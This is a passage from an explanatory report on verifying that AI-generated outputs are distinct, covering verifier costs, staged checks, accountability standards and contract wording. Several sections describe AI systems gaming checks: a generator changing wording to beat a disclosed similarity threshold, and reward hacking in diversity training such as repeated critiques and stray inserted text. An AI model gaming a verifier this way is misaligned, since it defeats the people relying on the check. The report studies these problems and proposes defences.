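| Embedding threshold | $0.0003 | $0.003 | $0.03 |
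| Person recruited through Prolific, every pair | $6 | $707 | $71,357 |
| Expert at $90 an hour, every pair | $34 | $3,713 | $374,625 |

Going from 100 outputs to 1,000 creates about 100 times as many pairs to compare and ten times as many outputs to read. A person would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to compare every pair in the larger set. The embedding program can compare them in about a second, using 1.5 billion multiplications.

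A judge can avoid much of this growth by grouping outputs as Zhang and colleagues do, comparing each new output with one member of each existing group. If 100 outputs fall into 20 groups, this takes at most 1,790 comparisons, which cost $3.40. If 1,000 outputs fall into 20 groups, it takes at most 19,790 comparisons, which cost about $38 instead of $949. If all the outputs are different, grouping doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

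The time and cost of a spot check depend on the size of the sample, not the size of the full set. Comparing all the pairs among 30 sampled outputs takes 3.6 hours and costs $62 through Prolific, whether the full set has 100 outputs or 1,000. The sample covers 8.8% of the pairs in the smaller set but less than 0.1% in the larger one.

### Cheaper judges

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, so using it to compare all 4,950 pairs would cost about 47 cents. The decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, which return probabilities instead of text, are cheaper still. The researchers collected 5,003 verdicts from each judge, close to the number needed here, but each verdict concerned one text and one criterion, so their bills are only a rough guide to the cost of comparing two outputs.

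| Judge | List price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of 5,003 verdicts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | $0.042 / free | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $1.84 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $4.18 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $20.59 | 16 minutes |

The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, cost slightly less than Jev and took about two and a half minutes, mainly because Perplexity limits requests per second. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran the language models with all the criteria for a text in one request, which narrowed the price gap. Across both arrangements, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long.

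List prices were a poor guide to the actual bills. Gemini's prices are three to four times Luna's, but its bill was 11 times as high. DeepSeek cost more than twice as much as Luna, despite its lower list prices. Both models generated far more reasoning. On seven of the nine sets of texts, Gemini used about 2.6 million reasoning tokens and DeepSeek about 3.0 million, compared with 0.3 million for Luna. The researchers also reached DeepSeek through an intermediary that charged about a third more than DeepSeek's own prices. A short trial on real pairs is a better guide to cost than a price list.

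At list price, running the 3.5 million tokens in the pairwise task through Jev would cost 15 cents, and running them through the Decider would cost 7 cents. In the study, each was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, although the decision models and language models often made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether decision models can recognise two outputs as duplicates, so a user would have to test this before relying on the saving.

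### Costs that price lists omit

Setting a threshold or measuring a judge's errors requires labelled pairs. Labelling 1,100 pairs, the number Zhang and colleagues used for their classifier, takes about nine hours at 30 seconds each. Paying one person to do this would cost $157 through Prolific or $825 for an expert at $90 an hour, and adding a second person would double the cost. For a single set of 100 outputs, even the Prolific labels cost 17 times as much as the pairwise judge they would be used to test. Spread over 100 similar sets, they cost $1.57 per set.

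Users have to repeat some of the work when a model changes. LLM Gateway's *Gemini Embedding 2*, a reseller's page for a Google embedding model, states that the model's embeddings are incompatible with its predecessor's, so a user who switches has to re-embed any stored outputs and reset the threshold. A judge model may also change without notice. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's requests named no fixed model version, so the same requests could return different verdicts later.

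If the user keeps the labelled pairs, retesting the pairwise judge on all 1,100 costs about $2. A few changed verdicts don't prove that the model has changed, because the same model can judge the same item differently. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Luna did so on 11 of 82 repeated items. Retesting for a new generator costs more, because the generator may produce different kinds of duplicates and require new labels.

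Google will double its prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, which would raise the pairwise task's cost from $3.53 to $7.05, not counting any reasoning.

Delay matters most when a system replaces rejected outputs and checks again. An embedding program finishes each round in seconds, while a judge model takes minutes or hours. Replacing ten of the 100 outputs creates 945 new pairs to check, with 900 between the new outputs and the remaining ones and 45 among the new ones. The pairwise judge can check them for $1.80, while a person needs almost another full working day.

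Finding suitable people also takes time and money. Prolific cites research suggesting that low pay attracts a narrower group of participants, and that the practical minimum is about $12.50 an hour for short studies and about $16 for 30-minute ones. At $16 an hour, comparing every pair through Prolific costs $943 instead of $707.

Rates for experts vary widely by field. Fortune (2026) found Mercor job postings ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, while *Metric Match* (2026) reports that oncologists can charge up to $500. Michael Kim writes in *Mercor*, an investor's profile of the company, that traditional recruiters take months to find specialists. A teacher who can ask a colleague avoids this search but still takes up the colleague's time.

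### The cost of errors

A cheap check can be an expensive choice if it misses duplicates that matter. The total cost of a verifier is:

Total = C + M × h + F × r

Here C is the cost of checking, M is the number of missed duplicates, and h is the harm each one causes. F is the number of good outputs the verifier rejects, and r is the cost of replacing one. Correctly rejected duplicates also need replacements, so h should include only the harm beyond r.

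Suppose ten of the 100 outputs duplicate others in the set, and the verifiers make the errors counted in the table below. These numbers are invented, and the pairwise judge is far more accurate than the one Ju and colleagues tested, which would mislabel about 890 of the distinct pairs as duplicates. The expert spends two minutes on each output, reading it once and sorting it into a pile by idea or method, which costs $300 in total.

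In the first case, a brainstorm, a missed duplicate wastes 30 seconds of a reader's time, worth 10 cents at $12 an hour. Replacing a good idea costs about 4 cents, because the generator has to reread the other ideas before writing a new one.

The second case is a bank of 100 exam questions. If the examiners discover a duplicate only after an exam, correcting the marks costs an assumed $500. Replacing a good question takes 20 minutes of an expert's time, or $30.

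| Verifier | Cost of checking | Duplicates missed | Good outputs rejected | Total, brainstorm | Total, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | 0 | $1.00 | $5,000 |
| Self-certification | $0.05 | 8 | 1 | $0.89 | $4,030 |
| Embedding threshold | $0.003 | 6 | 5 | $0.80 | $3,150 |
| Judge comparing every pair | $9.41 | 3 | 20 | $10.51 | $2,109 |
| Expert | $300 | 2 | 1 | $300.24 | $1,330 |

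For the brainstorm, the embedding threshold is cheapest before labelling costs, but it saves only 20 cents compared with no check, so it would take about 800 brainstorms to recover the $157 spent on labelled pairs. Self-certification needs no labelled pairs, so it is cheaper for a single session. Having a judge compare every pair costs more than the duplicates themselves.

The expert is cheapest overall for the exam questions, despite charging thousands of times as much as the generator or the embedding program. This result depends on how much each missed duplicate costs. Below about $15, not checking at all would be cheapest. Between $15 and $50, self-certification would be cheapest, and above $50 the expert would be.

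With these error counts, the pairwise judge is never the cheapest verifier for the exam, however much harm a missed duplicate causes. Replacing the 20 good questions it rejects costs $600, twice the expert's fee. Checking the reported pairs by hand before writing new questions would avoid most of that expense.

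## Combining verifiers and writing the assignment down

A program can compare every pair in a large set with very little compute, but a person has time to read only a few. A staged check starts with the verifiers that take the least time and compute, and forwards only suspicious pairs to those that take more.

### A check in four stages

The check starts with a program that removes exact copies. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, gives each text a fingerprint based only on the fields that matter for the task, so texts with identical fields get the same fingerprint. For the teacher's problems, that would mean leaving out the numbering, because otherwise the same problem labeled "Problem 4" in one place and "Problem 17" in another would not match.

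An embedding filter then scores the remaining pairs and sends the most similar ones to a judge model. A person reads the pairs that the judge flags, plus a random sample of those that the filter or the judge cleared.

Researchers already use parts of this design to clean datasets. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes an opening phrase shared by all the texts, then sends pairs with a similarity above 0.65 to a judge model. The judge reads each pair three times, and two "duplicate" verdicts are enough to confirm a duplicate. The low threshold makes sense here because the judge checks every pair the filter flags.

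*Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tests Russian-language models, also has a judge confirm duplicates before deletion, but it sets the filter's threshold using instructions written by experts. A generated instruction goes to the judge if its similarity score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores among those instructions. This method needs no labelled duplicates, but it provides no estimate of how many duplicates the filter misses.

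*SemHash-LLM* (2026) uses the judge model only for pairs on which the automatic measures are inconclusive, about 3% of the total. The judge can also label a pair "contained", which would suit a problem that is a special case of another.

Suppose the teacher's 100-problem workbook has no exact copies, but 20 of its 4,950 pairs are duplicates. The filter forwards 248 pairs, including 18 of the duplicates. The judge has the error rates that Ju and colleagues measured, so it catches 74% of duplicates and wrongly flags 18% of distinct pairs:

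- Duplicates flagged: 18 × 0.74 ≈ 13.3
- Distinct pairs flagged: 230 × 0.18 ≈ 41.4

The teacher's colleague therefore has about 55 pairs to read. If he makes no mistakes, he finds 13 of the 20 duplicates. The table compares this with simpler arrangements, assuming each pair takes 30 seconds to read.

| Arrangement | Pairs the colleague reads | Reading time | Duplicates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague alone | 4,950 | 41 hours | 20 |
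| Judge, then colleague | 902 | 7.5 hours | 15 |
| Filter, then colleague | 248 | 2 hours | 18 |
| Filter, judge, then colleague | 55 | 27 minutes | 13 |

With these numbers, the filter provides most of the benefit. Adding the judge saves the colleague a little over an hour and a half but leaves five more duplicates undetected. That may be acceptable for a workbook but not for an exam, where he should read all 248 forwarded pairs himself.

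The filter's figures are invented, and a real filter could do much worse if the duplicates reuse a method in a new setting. The judge might also do worse than in the test, because the distinct pairs it receives are the ones that look most alike. If the judge's errors were independent, taking the majority of three verdicts would help, and the colleague would read about 35 pairs and find 15 duplicates. Three runs of one model probably repeat many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

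### Finding what the filter missed

The filter passed 4,702 pairs as distinct, but two of them are duplicates. The judge and the colleague will miss both if they read only forwarded pairs. Finding them requires checking pairs that the filter passed.

A small sample is unlikely to include either of the two pairs. If the colleague draws 100 of the 4,702 pairs at random, he has a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. Comparing 30 randomly chosen problems with one another raises the chance to about 17%.

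The sample is more useful for detecting a filter that has failed badly. If the filter had passed 100 duplicate pairs instead of two, a random sample of 100 pairs would include at least one of them 88% of the time. The teacher would then know that she needs a lower threshold or a different filter.

The 193 pairs that the judge called different need their own sample. About five of them are duplicates, a rate of 2.4%, compared with 0.04% among the pairs that the filter passed. Reading 100 of the 193 would turn up two or three duplicates on average. If the colleague drew one sample from both groups together, nearly all of it would come from the pairs that the filter passed, because that group is much larger.

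A team that reviews only flagged pairs can correct false alarms but not misses. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests whether removing repeated passages from a model's source material changes its answers. A panel of judge models flagged pairs of answers that it judged materially different, and a person reviewed every flagged pair. The reviewer could choose among five verdicts, including "uncertain", which left the panel's majority verdict in place. The review could lower the count of material differences but not raise it, because nobody rechecked the pairs the panel had passed.

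### Performing a check and answering for it

A program or a model can perform a check, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable for the result. If the workbook contains duplicates, a judge model can't refund the teacher or explain to pupils why two exam papers had the same question. Someone also chose the judge, wrote its criterion and decided its error rate was acceptable.

Manufacturers and regulators have long needed to say who checked a product, and on whose behalf. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for the vocabulary of such checks, distinguishes three cases:

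- A first-party activity is one that the provider of the product performs.
- A second-party activity is one performed by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer.
- A third-party activity is one performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

Suppose a publisher generates the workbook with AI and sells it to the teacher. The publisher's own check is a first-party activity, even if it hires a consultant to do it, because the standard also counts outsiders who act on the provider's behalf and under its control. By the same reasoning, a judge model that the publisher runs is part of a first-party check, whichever company trained it. If the teacher asks her colleague to check the workbook, that is a second-party activity.

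ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by third parties and call a first-party statement a "declaration". By these definitions, a generator's self-certification is at most evidence for a declaration by the publisher. The generator can't make the declaration itself, because the parties in the definitions are people and organisations.

The standard also separates testing from what follows. Someone reviews whether the tests were suitable and adequate, decides whether they show that the product meets the requirement, and may then issue a statement. For the workbook, the filter and the judge supply test results, and a named person at the publisher should make the decision. Under the standard, such a statement isn't by itself a legal guarantee, so a buyer who wants refunds for duplicates has to put that in the contract.

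Independence in this sense means freedom from another party's control, which doesn't rule out shared errors. A third-party laboratory that is independent of the publisher could still use a judge built on the same model as the generator, and that judge might miss the generator's typical duplicates. The teacher therefore has to ask both who controls the check and which model performs it.

NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, is a second precedent. It gives an example of a table that defines how a project will verify all its requirements, and advises engineers to identify a verification approach while they are still developing the requirements. The table includes only statements that contain the word "shall", and lists a unique identifier and source document for each.

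Under this rule, a prompt requirement such as "no two problems shall have the same method" belongs in the matrix, but "the problems should feel fresh" does not. The identifier is useful when a prompt goes through several drafts, because it shows which draft each verdict applies to.

Planning a check doesn't automatically assign anyone to do it. NASA's software engineering handbook requires projects to identify where they will document verification results and corrective action, but notes that this requirement doesn't give the work to any specific organisation. Each project has to assign the work itself, and so does anyone who writes a distinctness clause.

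### What an assignment has to state

The table fills in an assignment for the workbook, using the staged check described above.

| Element | Entry for the workbook |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Two problems are duplicates if a pupil who has solved one can solve the other by changing only names, numbers or setting |
| Verifier and version | A named embedding model and judge model, each with its version, the judge's full prompt, and the colleague |
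| What each verifier sees | Filter: the problems with names and numbers replaced by placeholders. Judge and colleague: the full problems, the criterion and six labelled pairs, but not the generator's labels |
| All pairs or a sample | Filter: all 4,950 pairs. Judge: all forwarded pairs. Colleague: all flagged pairs, 100 that the judge passed, and 30 random problems compared with one another |
| Threshold | The filter forwards pairs above a score set on labelled pairs. The teacher accepts the workbook once every confirmed duplicate has a replacement |
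| Who settles disagreement | The teacher |
| What follows a failure | The generator replaces one problem from each confirmed pair, and the same verifiers compare the new problem with the other 99. The process stops after three rounds |

The threshold entry contains two rules, one for which pairs get a closer look and one for whether the teacher accepts the set. If the entry gives only "threshold: 0.8", readers can't tell whether a pair at 0.81 is a duplicate or just needs a closer look.

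The entry on what to do when an answer fails the check can affect the amount of computation more than any other entry. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) had a DeepSeek model list possible concerns about ten research papers, keeping 512 per paper, and counted how many of 178 target issues the lists covered. One version kept repeated concerns. The other rejected any concern too close to one it had already accepted, gave the model a list of concerns to avoid, and continued until it had 512.

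| | Repeats kept | Repeats rejected and replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Issues covered, out of 178 | 80 | 140 |
| Requests to the model | 525 | 1,905 |
| Tokens used | 18.66 million | 96.61 million |

Replacing repeats covered 75% more issues but used about five times as many tokens. The model had to write 16,143 concerns to fill 5,120 places, and the last 128 places per paper added only nine issues in total. New ideas become harder to find as a set grows, so an assignment should limit the number of rounds and allow the model to deliver fewer outputs than requested.

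### "Give twenty different examples", rewritten

The vague clause "give twenty different examples" leaves all these elements open. Suppose the teacher wants problems for a class discussion, where a repeat wastes a minute. She could write:

> Give up to twenty fair division problems for a class discussion. Two problems count as the same if a pupil who has solved one could solve the other by changing only names, numbers or the setting. For example, "Ana cuts a cake and Ben chooses" is the same as "Chloe divides a field and Dev chooses". First list short labels, each naming the reasoning a problem requires, and replace any label that repeats an earlier one. Then write each problem under its label. If you run out of different ideas, stop and tell me how many you found. I will read the labels and cross out any repeats.

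The generator does most of the checking here, but the teacher makes the final decision and can test the labels herself. Asking for labels first follows Deng and colleagues' finding that models produced more varied ideas when they began with short titles. "Up to twenty" removes the pressure to pad the list. The clause doesn't mention a model version or a similarity threshold because a careful check would be more trouble than the duplicates.

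Now suppose an examination board needs twenty problems for twenty sittings of the same exam. A candidate who hears about one sitting shouldn't gain an advantage in another. The board could write this into its contract with a supplier:

> The supplier shall deliver twenty fair division problems with solutions, and no two problems shall be duplicates. Two problems are duplicates if a candidate who has read the solution to one could solve the other by changing only names, numbers or the setting. Annex A gives ten labelled pairs, including borderline cases. Before the check, the board shall add three disguised copies of delivered problems. Two mathematics teachers chosen by the board shall then compare every pair, separately and without AI tools. They shall see the problems, the solutions and Annex A, but not the supplier's labels or any similarity scores. If a teacher misses any of the disguised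 copies, another teacher shall repeat that teacher's check. A pair that both teachers report is a duplicate. If only one reports it, the chief examiner shall decide. The supplier shall replace one problem from each duplicate pair, and both teachers shall compare each replacement with all the other problems. If duplicates remain after two rounds, the board may reject the set. The head of assessment shall sign the final decision and keep a record of every verdict.

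This version uses no filter or judge model. Twenty problems and three planted copies form 253 pairs, which take each teacher a little over two hours at 30 seconds a pair, or longer if the solutions are hard to follow. A staged check would save some of that time but add its own misses. It is worthwhile for larger sets, where people can't read every pair.

### Whether to tell the generator how its work will be checked

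Both rewritten clauses tell the generator what counts as a duplicate, so it can avoid producing some of them. In the software project Anthropic described, the generating and evaluating agents went further and agreed on what "done" meant, and how to test it, before the generator wrote any code. One stage had 27 test criteria.

The wording of a criterion can also make outputs more alike. The developer found that phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed designs towards one particular look. Praise for "elegant, surprising problems" might likewise lead to twenty problems with the same kind of surprise. Describing what makes two outputs duplicates is safer than describing an ideal output.

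Naming the verifier in the prompt is riskier than stating the criterion. If the prompt says that a program will reject pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8, the generator can comply by changing a problem's setting and vocabulary while keeping its method. It has less room to do this if the prompt says only that problems with the same method are duplicates. This effect is a reason for caution but is not established, because there is little direct evidence on how models respond to such information in a single request.

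A buyer has good reason to disclose more to a supplier than to the supplier's model. A company that agrees to deliver distinct problems needs to know how the buyer will test them to price the work or dispute a rejection. The contract can name the verifiers and thresholds, while the prompt contains only the criterion and the examples. The buyer should keep the planted copies and the choice of random sample hidden from both the supplier and the model until the check is over.

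Keeping the verifier secret is less effective when the generator gets several attempts, because each rejection reveals something about the verifier. Feedback such as "problems 4 and 17 both use cut-and-choose" helps the generator fix the real fault, while "similarity 0.83, limit 0.80" can lead it to change just a few words.

### When the verdict becomes a training reward

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Any weakness in the verifier then becomes a way to get a high reward, a problem known as reward hacking.

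Li and colleagues tested DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), a method that trains a model for both quality and variety. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier trained on human labels judges which of them are equivalent. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug", each scores 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three, while the remaining jokes score 1.

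DARLING normalises this score to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a quality reward:

reward = quality × diversity

In mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an unusual wrong solution earns nothing. A correct solution earns less if the model keeps producing it.

Li and colleagues compared this classifier with a reward for four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, after training on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The length-adjusted win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compares answers. The last column shows the NoveltyBench count.

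| Reward used in training | Win rate | Different answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only, standard method | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone more than halved the number of different answers. DARLING kept the original variety and had the highest win rate. The word-overlap reward came close to DARLING on quality but recovered much less variety.

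Part of DARLING's advantage comes from omitting a rescaling step rather than from the classifier. The standard method divides rewards by how much they vary within each set of answers, which can magnify trivial differences. The last three rows leave this step out. Omitting it accounts for more than half of the gain in win rate over the standard method. It also matters for variety, since the classifier reward with rescaling produced only 3.35 different answers.

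Another weakness of the variety score is that NoveltyBench's classifier and the one that supplied DARLING's reward were trained on the same human labels. If both classifiers treat some superficial difference as real, training would teach the model to produce that difference, and the benchmark would count it as a success.

In one published example, a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and didn't want to hear the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterward, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a shopper who wanted another shop would disagree.

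The mathematics results aren't circular in this way, because a program checks whether each answer is correct. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, the average chance that at least one of 128 attempts solved a competition problem was 53.4% after training for quality alone, 54.5% with the word-overlap reward and 61.0% with DARLING. For the larger model, DARLING beat training for quality alone by about 10 percentage points. The classifier used here agreed with held-out labels 89% of the time, but those labels came from another language model, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

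A later test was less favourable. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING's published recipe and found more variety, with average accuracy on seven general benchmarks almost unchanged. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%. With a different mix of training prompts, average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.9%. The paper promotes a rival method, MoDA, so there was less reason to find the best settings for DARLING.

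MoDA rewards an answer for its embedding distance from the most similar of five others, but only if its quality passes a minimum based on the untrained model's answers to the same prompt. It also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. Rewarding difference alone produced the highest diversity scores, but the model's accuracy collapsed when prompted for varied answers.

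Even with these safeguards, MoDA improved most on measures that resemble its reward. Across four tests, the average embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.42, while a separate classifier's diversity score rose only from 0.43 to 0.48. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is reason to distrust the larger gain. When the model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, it named six different books under six numbered roles. Three of the titles contained "night", and a fourth contained "midnight".

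Other projects have found similar problems and tried different remedies:

- *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives its diversity reward only to correct solutions, because variety is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems. It also reduces the weight of this reward during training.
- In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for critiques that resembled human ones and learned to repeat the same critique. The researchers then told the checking model to look for repeated arguments first.
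- *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification signal inserted stray non-English text into stories.

An assignment should therefore state whether anyone may use the verdicts for training. If so, the buyer needs a different verifier for the final check, preferably one trained on different labels. The training verifier's error rates also need to be measured again on the new model's outputs, because training may have removed only the duplicates that verifier could detect.
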